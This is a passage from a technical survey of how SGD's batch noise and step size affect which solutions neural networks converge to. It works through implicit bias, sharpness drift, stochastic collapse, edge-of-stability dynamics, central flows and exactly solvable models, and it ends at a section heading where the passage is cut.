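If there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Suppose the only example has features (1, 2) and label 2. The coefficients (0.4, 0.8) fit it with the smallest sum of squares, and the coefficients (0, 1) fit it with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a new input (1, 0), the first set predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.

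The imbalance uⱼ² − vⱼ² influences which fit gradient flow finds. Call it Dⱼ. Under gradient flow, the slope of the loss with respect to βⱼ changes that coefficient at a rate proportional to

uⱼ² + vⱼ² = √(Dⱼ² + 4βⱼ²)

If the imbalances are large and equal, all coefficients respond at about the same rate, and training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If the imbalances are tiny, a coefficient that is already large responds much faster than one near zero. A few coefficients then outgrow the rest and fit the data on their own, which gives a sparse solution (one with few nonzero coefficients).

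Each SGD step multiplies Dⱼ by 1 − η²r²xⱼ², where r is the residual on the chosen example and xⱼ is that example's value of feature j. SGD therefore shrinks the imbalances before it reaches a perfect fit. Gradient descent with the same step size also shrinks them, but less, because it averages rxⱼ over all examples before squaring, so positive and negative values partly cancel.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this into a theorem. They studied stochastic gradient flow, which adds to gradient flow a continuous random force with approximately the covariance of SGD's batch noise. All coefficients start at zero, and a number α sets the size of the starting weights, with Dⱼ proportional to α². If the step size γ is small enough, the run converges with high probability to a perfect fit. It is the fit that gradient flow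 would have found from smaller starting weights:

α∞ = α · exp(−2γ cⱼ ∫L dt)

Here cⱼ is the mean square of feature j, and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. The noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so its effect is limited, unlike in the label-noise theorems. The effect is greater if the loss falls slowly, because the noise then has more time to act.

In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 features, only five of them relevant, SGD reached a lower test error than gradient descent for a wide range of starting weights. Pesme and colleagues report that the errors differed by more than a factor of ten.

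This is a helpful fork in the full sense, since the two solutions have equal training loss but make different predictions. Noiseless training also finds the sparse solution if it starts from smaller weights, but progress is slow at first because the loss has a saddle point where all weights are zero. Sparsity helps only if few features matter. If the label depended a little on every feature, the solution with the smallest sum of squares could predict better.

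#### Adding label noise

With label noise, the imbalances keep shrinking, so the effect no longer depends on how quickly the loss falls. Li and colleagues studied a version of this model in which only κ of d features matter. They proved that SGD with label noise can recover the right coefficients from any starting scale with on the order of κ ln d examples, while gradient descent that starts with large weights needs on the order of d. If ten of 10,000 features matter, that is about 92 examples for SGD with label noise and 10,000 for gradient descent, ignoring constants.

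#### The same model with fresh data

Online training would remove this fork. If fresh examples are unlimited and no feature is a combination of the others, only one set of coefficients minimizes the population loss. Noise can still shrink the imbalances, but after convergence this only changes how each coefficient splits into uⱼ and vⱼ. The same drift is therefore consistent with the fork-in-the-road hypothesis offline and with the golden-path hypothesis online, if the golden path refers to functions rather than parameters.

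### When SGD drifts toward sharper minima

The penalty in the modified loss measures how much gradients fluctuate, not sharpness. Noise led to flatter minima in the results so far because these networks have one output. With several outputs, gradient fluctuation and sharpness can differ, so noise need not lead to flatter minima.

Xu, Beneventano, Chuang and Ziyin worked out the difference exactly for deep linear networks in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* For squared error at a minimum, the Hessian trace adds up each output's sensitivity to the weights, counting all outputs equally. The gradient fluctuation adds up the same sensitivities, but multiplies each by the variance of that output's label noise. The two quantities are proportional if all outputs are equally noisy and their errors are independent. Otherwise, SGD can reduce its fluctuations by shifting sensitivity from outputs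 with noisy labels to outputs with clean ones.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs is enough to see this. Its task is to return its inputs, which are independent with variance 1. Hidden neuron k multiplies input k by aₖ, and output k divides the result by aₖ, so the network is correct for any nonzero a₁ and a₂. Its Hessian trace is

2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2/a₁² + 2/a₂²

The lowest value is 8, at a₁ = a₂ = 1. If σₖ² is the variance of the label noise on output k, the gradient fluctuation is

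(σ₁² + σ₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2σ₁²/a₁² + 2σ₂²/a₂²

With equal noise, the fluctuation is also lowest at a₁ = a₂ = 1. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.1, it is lowest when a₁² is about 1.41 and a₂² about 0.14, where the Hessian trace is 18.7. If σ₂ is instead 0.01, the trace at the point of lowest fluctuation is 146, about 18 times its smallest possible value.

This happens because the noisy output also has a weight on the hidden neuron that carries the clean signal. Each error in the noisy label makes this weight fluctuate in proportion to a₂, so a small a₂ reduces the fluctuation. A small a₂ also makes 1/a₂ large, which makes the clean output very sensitive to the first layer, but the clean output's errors are so small that this adds little to the fluctuation.

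Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear networks of any depth, all solutions with the lowest fluctuation have the same sharpness. Up to constants that depend on the task, this sharpness lies between the depth times the square root of the imbalance and the depth times the imbalance, where the imbalance is the ratio of the largest to the smallest label-noise variance. The sharpness can therefore be arbitrarily high, even though much flatter solutions exist.

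The final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights, which helps explain contradictory reports about whether SGD is biased toward flat minima. Sharpness rises in a run that starts in a flat region and falls in one that starts in a sharp region, even if both end at the same value. Rising sharpness during training is therefore not evidence that SGD is biased toward sharp minima.

#### Tests on other networks

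Xu and colleagues compared equal with unequal label noise in several small networks:

- In a three-layer linear network with two outputs, the standard deviations of the noise were 10 and 0.1, or 10 for both outputs. In the unequal case, their formula gives a Hessian trace of about 258, compared with a minimum of 12.
- A network with four rectified linear units learned to imitate one with 100 such units. The standard deviations were 3 and 0.03, or 3 for both outputs.
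- A network with 128 hidden units classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. The standard deviation was 10 for five of the classes and 1 for the others, or 10 for all.
- A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, imitated a larger one. The standard deviation was 4 for one output and 0.04 for the others, or 4 for all.

Unequal noise led to sharper solutions each time and in a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time. Total noise cannot explain this, because it was higher in the comparison runs with equal noise. Sharpness generally rose with the imbalance and then leveled off. Xu and colleagues think the most unbalanced runs were too short to reach their final sharpness.

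When training of the linear network switched partway through from batches of ten to gradient descent on a single batch of 1,000 examples, the sharpness stopped rising. This is the most direct evidence that batch noise drives the drift, since the exact gradient at a minimum doesn't depend on the variance of the label noise.

Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so noise can systematically change the sharpness in online training too. In the linear network, this change again affects only the weights, because all its minima compute the same function. Xu and colleagues did not compare the predictions of the other networks.

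The theory starts from the modified loss, so it is also limited to small steps and does not describe how a run reaches its final sharpness. The experiments used tiny networks and noise that was far more unequal than most data sets probably contain. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may occur naturally in language, because some words are easy to predict from context and others are not, but they did not train a language model on text.

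### Attraction to smaller networks

Noise can also draw a run toward weights that are not a minimum. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever batches it gets. Two kinds are common in neural networks. In the first, a neuron's bias and all the weights into and out of it are zero. If its activation function maps zero to zero, their gradients are zero on every example, so they stay zero. In the second, two neurons in a layer have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases the network is equivalent to one with fewer neurons.

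Under some conditions, SGD moves toward such a set even though the training loss is lower elsewhere. In the two-weight example, the set is the point u = v = 0, a saddle point that noiseless training moves away from. If u and v are small and equal, each step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies both by about 1.1.

Now suppose that every label is off by either +5 or −5, with equal probability. Each step then multiplies the weights by 1.6 or 0.6. The average is still 1.1, but one step of each kind together multiply the weights by 0.96, so in a typical run the weights shrink by about 2% per step until the network outputs practically zero for every input. With batches of two, the errors cancel half of the time and the weights typically grow by about 4% per step, so the batch size alone determines whether the network in this example learns anything.

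Chen and colleagues proved a general condition for one weight θ and a continuous-time version of SGD. The point θ = 0 attracts the run if

L''(0) + ½D''(0) > 0

where D is η/(2B) times the variance of the gradient from a single example. At a saddle point or a maximum, L''(0) can be negative, but enough noise can outweigh it. In the two-weight example, collapse requires a label-noise variance above roughly 2B/η. For η = 0.1 this is 20 for batches of one and 40 for batches of two, and the errors of ±5 have a variance of 25.

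#### How collapse could help

In real networks, collapse would usually affect only some neurons. Chen and colleagues analyzed a two-layer linear network trained on noisy labels from a simpler network. Under their assumptions, the network learns each pattern in the data independently, and strong noise stops it from learning the weak ones. The weak patterns mostly reflect errors in the training labels, so leaving them out improves predictions on new data.

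Fresh data has no fixed label errors to memorize, and a weak pattern is more likely to be real. Collapse would then look like a harmful fork, but a run could recover from it. In the two-weight example, 1,000 steps with errors of ±5 typically shrink the weights by a factor of almost a billion. Once the noise is gone, the weights grow by 10% per step and regain their old size in a little over 200 steps. In the switching test, this recovery would appear as a delay, which the golden path hypothesis allows.

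#### Evidence from image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers, they found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and nearly identical outgoing weights. They counted independent neurons by leaving out those with very small weights and treating each group of near-duplicates as one. Larger step sizes generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell most sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as expected if collapse removes spare capacity.

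They also trained both types of network at a step size of 0.1 and reduced it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving after about 10,000 steps, but runs that stayed at the large step size for longer had fewer independent neurons and reached higher test accuracy after the reduction. These results, averaged over eight runs, suggest that the network keeps changing after its loss has stopped improving, as the curves did in Blanc and colleagues' experiment. They do not establish that having fewer independent neurons caused the higher accuracy.

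The evidence about batch noise is weaker. In theory, smaller batches should strengthen collapse just as larger steps do, since D depends on η/B. But when Chen and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of independent neurons changed in what they call complex ways, without the clear trend they had found for step size. The image classifier results therefore associate larger steps with simpler networks, but they don't show that batch noise is the reason.

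## Is the difference due to the noise or to the size of the step?

Larger steps can change where training ends up even when every gradient is exact. Gradient flow and gradient descent with small or large steps are all noiseless, but they can reach different weights. So an experiment that changes both the step size and the batch size can show a fork that batch noise did not cause.

### Where gradient descent leaves gradient flow

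The stability limit mentioned earlier follows from the bowl with curvature λ, where each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. The weight shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means

λ < 2/η

Gradient flow has no such limit and shrinks the weight at any positive curvature.

Suppose a bowl has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement in the steep direction by −0.8, and the run converges. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so the run diverges in the steep direction but still converges in the other.

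A bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so a diverging run keeps diverging. In a valley, the curvature can vary along the floor, so a diverging run can move to a flatter place. The network that multiplies its input by u and then by v has a sharpness of 4.25 at the perfect solution (2, ½). Gradient flow that reaches this point stays there, and so does gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, which is stable up to a sharpness of 20.

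With a step size of 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. A run that starts close to (2, ½) bounces across the valley in growing swings until the error uv − 1 is about 0.2 in size. These errors shrink the imbalance u² − v², as label noise did earlier, and carry the run toward the flatter part of the valley. Once the sharpness is below 4, the swings die down. After about 40 steps, the run has nearly settled at a sharpness of about 3.7. The run used no batches or label errors. *Rod Flow* (2026) shows similar behavior on another loss with two weights.

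### The edge of stability

Neural networks tend to reach this limit on their own. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with exact gradients. At a very small step size, the sharpness (the top Hessian eigenvalue) rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

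At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike, but the run did not diverge. The loss began to fall again, with many ups and downs, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training.

In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit, so the larger step size had been keeping it from rising.

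This effect can be very large. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 to remain stable along that whole path. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, they found that gradient descent reaches the edge of stability at every reasonable step size.

Progressive sharpening does not always occur, and nobody has fully explained it. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness typically falls at the end of training.

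### Central flows

A run at the edge of stability follows a jagged path, but its local average can be smooth. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) derives a differential equation, called a central flow, for this average.

Let S be the sharpness, q the direction of greatest curvature, and x the run's displacement along q from its average position w. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

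∇L(w) + xSq + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign as the run swings from one side to the other, so it averages out. The last term does not, because x² is positive on both sides. Here ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, so the swings push the run toward lower sharpness. If V is the average of x², the average position follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½V∇S)

where t counts steps. To find V, they use the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Let α = −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩, which measures how strongly gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Under the equation above, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βV). At the edge this rate is zero, so V = 2α/β. Below the edge V is zero, and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. When several eigenvalues reach the limit, a matrix takes the place of V.

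Cohen and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a step size of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow in weight space throughout, while its distance from gradient flow kept growing. The calculated V matched the size of the actual swings.

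They found similar agreement for several other architectures. The networks' predictions generally matched those of the central flow, while gradient flow took a different path through function space. So in offline training, the step size can change what a network computes even without batch noise.

The approximation gets worse at larger step sizes, after large spikes in the loss, and in networks with ReLU activations. It is generally less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. *Edge Flow* (2026) compared a gradient descent run on a convolutional network with two flows, the central flow and one it introduced. Both flows matched the run on every measure, but they were closer to each other in weight space than either was to the run.

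The derivation is not a proof, but Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives it a firmer basis. The paper assumes a steep valley whose floor has a weak slope, proportional to a small number ε. As ε goes to zero, a formal expansion of gradient descent gives the central flow. The weights swing back and forth across the valley at every step, the sharpness fluctuates over about ε^(−1/2) steps (100 for ε = 0.0001), and the weights move along the valley over about 1/ε steps (10,000 for the same ε). The expansion is still not rigorous, and Berthier notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

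### Is a central flow the golden path?

The preprint that named the two hypotheses used gradient flow as its noiseless ideal. At realistic step sizes, a central flow better describes what a noiseless run does. Cohen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the central flow is arguably the "true" training process and that gradient descent is a noisy version of it.

The comparison with a golden path works well for the loss, which never rises along a central flow. At the edge, the swings around the flow add V/η to this loss on average, much as batch noise adds loss in a bowl. A noiseless run with large steps therefore has its own scatter, which cutting the step size removes. This could explain part of the sudden drop in loss after the preprint's step-size cuts.

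Each step size η has its own central flow. The step size determines both how fast the run moves and which regions it can enter, because the sharpness must stay below 2/η. If the sharpness reaches this limit, runs with small and large steps follow different paths, even when compared at the same training time, measured as step size times number of steps. The path could therefore be golden only for a given step size, which is all the conference version of the hypothesis requires.

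From any given point, gradient flow also lowers the loss faster per unit of training time than a central flow does, because the central flow must discard the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. In this sense, the preprint's view of gradient flow as the ideal if computation were free is correct, but following it on the VGG network would take an enormous number of steps.

A bigger problem is that the theory covers only full-batch training. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to momentum, Adam and AdamW, but still without batch noise. Cohen and colleagues doubt that SGD's weights must swing around any deterministic path. They ask whether some equation could predict the network's loss and outputs during SGD, even if not its weights. This idea is close to the golden path hypothesis.

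### What batch noise adds

As mentioned earlier, SGD usually settles at a sharpness below 2/η, especially with small batches. Batch noise can affect stability because batches differ in their curvature as well as their gradients. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derived equations for the mean and covariance of the weights that keep these effects apart. For a bowl with average curvature λ, they imply that the jitter settles at a variance of

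(η/B)σ² / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηs²/B)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient at the minimum, and s² the variance of the curvature, both for single examples. If s is zero, this is the jitter formula from the first section. Gradient noise appears only in the numerator, so it increases the scatter but leaves the limit on the step size unchanged. Differences in curvature appear in the denominator and lower the limit. The jitter grows without bound at the following limit, which for batches of one is the same as Wu and colleagues' stability condition:

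λ + s²/(Bλ) = 2/η

At full batch, the term with s² disappears, and Schmid and Murray's equations also reproduce the central flow. They tested the equations on a deep linear network and on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The equations predicted the average path better than gradient flow did, but failed where the distribution of weights across runs was far from a bell curve.

#### Batch sharpness

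Neural networks have no single number s, so one needs a measure of what SGD experiences at each step. Andreyev and Beneventano, in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose batch sharpness:

E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch, and E is the average over batches. The ratio is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with large gradients.

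In the two-example problem from the second section, the full-batch sharpness near x = 1 is 2, the average of the two examples' curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8. With one example per batch, the gradients are proportional to the curvatures, so the batch sharpness is (0.2³ + 3.8³)/(0.2² + 3.8²), or about 3.8. At a step size of 0.7 the limit is 2.9, which is why SGD leaves this minimum and gradient descent does not. At x = 0, the batch sharpness is 2, which is below the limit.

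Andreyev and Beneventano measured batch sharpness in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14, trained with squared error on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. At every batch size, it rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value, while the full-batch sharpness settled lower. They also proved that if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the average squared length of the batch gradients grows exponentially, at least for a while.

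#### Changing the settings midway

A quantity can hover near 2/η without limiting training. Even on a bowl-shaped loss where training is stable, the noise of SGD makes a related ratio settle at exactly 2/η, whatever the curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the settings partway through training.

Raising the step size or reducing the batch size after batch sharpness had reached 2/η made the loss spike, and the run moved to a region where batch sharpness was back near the limit. The same changes made earlier caused no spike. The full-batch sharpness was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not have caused the instability. Lowering the step size or raising the batch size instead started a new phase of sharpening.

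They also trained with exact gradients plus artificial noise and compared the results with SGD at a batch size of 16. Randomly reweighting the training examples held the sharpness well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise did not, even when its covariance matched that of SGD's noise. Reweighting changes both the gradient and the curvature at each step, while Gaussian noise changes only the gradient. This supports the idea that differences in curvature matter, as they do in the bowl. It may also explain why multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor worked so well as a substitute for small batches in Hoffer and colleagues' experiments.

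*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) found a similar regime for SGD with momentum, where the details depend on batch size. The evidence from these studies concerns stability and does not show whether the networks learned different functions.

### The stochastic sharpness gap

How far below 2/η does the full-batch sharpness settle? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis derived a formula for this in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*:

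ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

Here α and β are the quantities from the central flow, except that β leaves out any part of ∇S along the steepest direction. σ² is now the variance of the batch gradient along that direction.

Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, and x the displacement along the steepest direction. Near the edge, one step of SGD gives approximately

x' = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ and y' = y + η(α − ½βx²)

where ζ is the batch noise along that direction. For y to stay constant on average, the average of x² must be 2α/β. This is the V of the central flow, and the noise does not change it. For V itself to stay constant,

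V = (1 + ηy)²V + η²σ²

The noise adds to the swings at every step, so the rest of the dynamics must shrink them. That requires y to be negative, and for small ηy the solution is y = −ησ²/(2V), which is the formula for the gap. It takes swings of a certain size to hold back progressive sharpening, and noise supplies part of them, so the balance occurs at a lower sharpness.

Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, so is the gap, provided that α and β do not change much with batch size. The derivation assumes that the landscape stays roughly constant, that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated, and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. The last assumption often fails because several eigenvalues reach the limit together.

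#### Prediction and measurement

The main test is the experiment on 5,000 photographs from the second section. The last column below takes the measured gap at a batch size of 50 and scales it by the factor for batches drawn without replacement:

| Batch size | Sharpness | Measured gap to full batch | Gap expected from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190.8 | 17.0 | 17.0 (by construction) |
| 100 | About 200 | About 8 | 8.4 |
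| 1,000 | 207.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2,500 | 207.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement is good for small batches. For large batches, the gaps are so small that variation between runs could explain the disagreement. The measured gap shrank faster than 1/B overall, but so did the measured noise variance, which fell roughly as B^−1.21.

Only the scaling of the gap has been tested, not its size. Liao and colleagues could not calculate the size because α was often negative when measured along the SGD run, and the theory requires the value of α along a smoother reference path. At a batch size of 200, the gap also shrank from 4.27 at a step size of 0.005 to 2.29 at 0.02, whereas the formula seems to imply that it grows with the step size. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β.

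The scaling cannot identify the mechanism either. The derivation treats batch noise as a random push and ignores differences in curvature between batches. But the variance of the curvature falls as 1/B, so these differences would also shift the limit in the bowl in proportion to 1/B. The experiments with artificial noise suggest that a random push alone is not enough, and both effects may contribute.

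If full-batch sharpness is proportional to 1/η, these measurements imply that raising the step size by about 9% would lower it roughly as much as going from full batch to batches of 50 did. The gap was much larger for a convolutional network, whose sharpness was 131 with batches of 50 and 202 with the full batch. By the same estimate, matching that gap would take a step size increase of about 54%. Even modest changes in step size can therefore hide or imitate the effect of batch noise on sharpness.

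With cross-entropy, the same convolutional network never reached the edge. Its sharpness peaked at roughly 95 and fell to about 15, and batch size made no meaningful difference. So the gap doesn't always appear in networks trained on a small data set.

### Language models trained with Muon

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. They studied the optimizer Muon without its usual momentum. Muon replaces each gradient matrix with a nearly orthogonal one, so the update has about the same strength in all the directions the gradient covers.

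In a bowl with one weight, when λ = 2/η, the loss stays the same from one step to the next, each update exactly reverses the one before, and the run is on the border between converging and diverging. Chen and colleagues show that with Muon these three things need not happen together.

One part of the account held up. In the measured runs, a version of sharpness suited to Muon's updates rose to about 2/η and leveled off. The curvature along the actual updates also approached the value at which a step leaves the loss unchanged on average. That value is 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible first-order progress that a noisy update achieves. ρ is 1 at full batch and lower for smaller batches, so with smaller batches the loss stops falling at a lower curvature.

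In the model with 130 million weights, trained with batches of 32, successive updates were almost perpendicular rather than reversed. In smaller test networks, larger batches brought the updates closer to reversal, but none reached it. A model can therefore be at the edge by one measure without bouncing back and forth as gradient descent does.

Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate partway through training in their two smaller models. This could raise the loss at first but still lead to a lower validation loss at the end of the schedule. A short-term rise in loss, whether from larger steps or smaller batches, is therefore a poor predictor of the final loss. These runs left out momentum, so they only partly reflect how people train with Muon in practice.

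### Which comparisons isolate the noise?

Only some well-known comparisons vary the batch size at a fixed step size, as a test of batch noise requires:

| Comparison | What changed | What it can tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' switch from gradient descent to SGD | Batch size | Effect of noise at that step size |
| Vyas and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-5m | Batch size | Effect of noise at that step size |
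| Vyas and colleagues' language models, trained with Adam | Batch size, and indirectly the length of the useful step | Effect of noise, including its effect on Adam |
| The preprint's second set of runs | Step size | Combined effect of noise and finite steps |
| Smith, Elsen and De's runs with the best step size for each batch size | Both | Whether large batches can match small ones |
| Fazla and colleagues' growing batches | Both | Which schedule works better |
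| Geiping and colleagues' full-batch training | Both, plus clipping and a penalty | Whether good results require randomness |

The offline advantage of small batches survives this sorting, because it appeared on CIFAR-5m at a fixed step size.

Matching the noise ratio η/B does not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the step size. A step size of 0.01 with batches of 50 has the same ratio as a step size of 0.1 with batches of 500, but the limit on sharpness is 200 for the first run and 20 for the second. The two runs are comparable only if both stay well below their limits.

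Holding the step size fixed also has a limitation, because the effect of noise can depend on it. In the two-example problem, batches of one lead to a different minimum at a step size of 0.7 but not at 0.5. A full test would therefore vary the batch size at each of several step sizes. Andreyev and Beneventano did this for sharpness, but they did not determine how the differences affect what the networks learn.

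## In which models can the question be settled by proof?

In some simple models, unlike in real networks, we can calculate how SGD on fresh data behaves and compare it with training on the exact gradient of the population loss. Some results support the fork-in-the-road hypothesis and others support the golden-path hypothesis, and the differences between the models help explain why.

### Least squares

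A least-squares model predicts the label as a weighted sum of the input features, so its loss is quadratic in the weights and its gradient is linear. The noise from sampling examples changes with the weights, but because the gradient is linear, the mean of many SGD runs still equals the noiseless run, as in the simplest golden path. The population loss is convex, so its average over the runs is at least as high as the loss at their mean, which means that noise never lowers the expected loss.

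Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, calculated how much it raises the loss. With many features, the randomness largely averages out, and nearly every run of SGD with batches of one has the same loss curve. At training time t, its population loss is that of gradient flow plus

∫₀ᵗ K(t, τ) L(τ) dτ

Here L(τ) is the training loss of SGD at an earlier time τ, and the nonnegative K describes how much of the noise from that time still affects the population loss. If the model cannot fit every example, some noise remains, but shrinking the step size slowly enough eventually removes the excess.

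This theorem covers reused data, so noise does not help least squares even in offline training. If gradient flow overfits, SGD overfits too. The diagonal linear networks of Pesme and colleagues also predict a weighted sum of the features, but noise led them to a better solution. The difference is that each coefficient in those networks is a product of two weights, which makes the gradient nonlinear in the weights.

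Paquette and colleagues give a corresponding equation for fresh data and prove that the equation for reused data approaches it as the data set grows. They do not prove that SGD itself follows the fresh-data equation, but the equation closely matched a run on a million computer-generated pictures of cars and planes.

#### Where a delay can come from

A simple case shows that noise can slow training even with plain SGD. Suppose there are d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and the labels have no noise. On average, one step of SGD with a batch of one multiplies the squared distance from the solution by

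1 − 2η + η²(d + 2)

A noiseless step multiplies the loss by (1 − η)². With 1,000 features and a step size of 0.001, this factor is about 0.998, compared with about 0.999 for a noisy step, so the noisy run needs twice as many steps for the same progress. If it switches to exact gradients after 2,000 steps, its loss then follows the noiseless curve about 1,000 steps late. The loss doesn't drop suddenly at the switch, because the curvature is the same in every direction and the scatter decays no faster than the rest of the error.

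A bowl with constant noise could not reproduce this delay. The golden path also has a limit, because SGD diverges at step sizes above roughly 2/d (0.002 in this case), while noiseless gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 2.

#### Better for the same amount of computation

A step with a batch of one takes much less computation than a step on the full data set, so SGD can still be faster. Paquette and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent with momentum. The number of passes through the data that momentum needs grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For SGD, the number depends on the ratio of a kind of average curvature to the smallest.

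Suppose the smallest curvature is 0.01, the average is 1 and the largest is 10,000. Momentum then needs on the order of 1,000 passes, and SGD on the order of 100. If the largest curvature is only 100, both need about 100 passes. Standard image data sets tend to have a few very large curvatures, which favors SGD.

Paquette and colleagues point out that this makes experiments hard to interpret. With a limited budget, SGD can reach a lower population loss because it has made more progress, even if its noise does not lead it to better solutions. They also stress that their results do not rule out a benefit of noise when the loss is not convex.

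### The order in which deep linear networks learn

Deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, but their loss is not convex and has saddle points. Corlouer and colleagues studied such networks with fresh data whose labels come from a fixed "teacher" matrix. This matrix can be split into modes. Each mode maps one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s, which is a singular value of the matrix.

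Let w be the strength that the network has learned for a mode. In a network with two layers, gradient flow changes it at the rate

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

The weight w grows slowly while it is small, then speeds up and stops at w = s. Stronger modes grow faster. If w starts at 0.001, modes with strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.4 are half learned at times 3.5, 4.7 and 7.5. The loss falls in stages as the network passes from one saddle point to the next.

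#### What noise adds

Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and let v = 2(s − w)² + σ², which is the variance of one example's gradient along the mode. During a short time dt, batch noise adds two things to the change in w:

- a random change with mean zero and variance 4(η/B)vw² dt
- an average upward push of (η/B)vw dt

The push arises because w is the product of two weights that receive the same noise. The weights rise and fall together, which raises their product on average. The random term is from the paper, and the formula for the push comes from expanding a single SGD step for two equal weights. Corlouer and colleagues give a different formula for the push, but theirs is also proportional to η/B. The label-noise part of their formula differs by a factor of two between two places in their paper.

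Both effects vanish at w = 0, so noise cannot start a mode that has no strength at all. While w is small, it typically grows at the rate

2s − (η/B)(2s² + σ²)

With the paper's default settings (η = 0.005 and B = 1) and no label noise, a mode of strength 1 has a growth rate of 1.99 instead of 2. Stronger modes still grow faster, so the order does not change. Only very strong label noise makes the rate negative, which is the collapse that Chen and colleagues described.

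In the experiments, SGD also learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but more slowly than gradient descent. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the continuous equations took 30. The theory therefore predicts the order much better than the speed.

Without label noise, each mode ends at exactly w = s, as under gradient flow. With label noise, w keeps fluctuating around s. For two layers, the variance of w is ησ²s/B, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 with the default settings, a label-noise variance of 0.1 and s = 1.

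#### Two assumptions

To treat each mode separately, Corlouer and colleagues assume that the weights are balanced and aligned. Balance means that neighboring layers share the strength of each mode equally, so u² = v² in a network with two weights u and v. Alignment means that each input pattern affects only its matching output pattern.

They tested both assumptions on networks with two and four layers. Unwanted links between modes were small for most of training, but a few peaked while the network was learning a mode. Networks that started balanced stayed nearly balanced. Those that started with ordinary random weights became more balanced relative to the size of their weights, mainly because the weights grew, but never as balanced as the first group. The order of learning was still as predicted, so it does not seem to depend on either assumption holding exactly.

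The theory also treats SGD as a continuous process, so it does not cover the effects of large steps.

#### The same networks can drift toward sharp minima

Xu and colleagues also studied deep linear networks on fresh data and found that noise can move them to much sharper minima. The two results are compatible because Corlouer and colleagues track the function the network computes, while Xu and colleagues track how the layers divide up that function. In the example with two hidden neurons, noise changed the weights a₁ and a₂, but the network still returned its inputs.

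Assuming balanced weights also rules out this drift. When the outputs have unequal label noise, the drift moves the weights away from balance, so the equations for separate modes no longer strictly apply. When the noise is equal, as in the analysis by Corlouer and colleagues, it favors balanced weights.

Such a hidden difference could matter if training continued on a new task, because how fast a product of weights changes depends on the size of each weight.

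### A step size at which noise changes the end point

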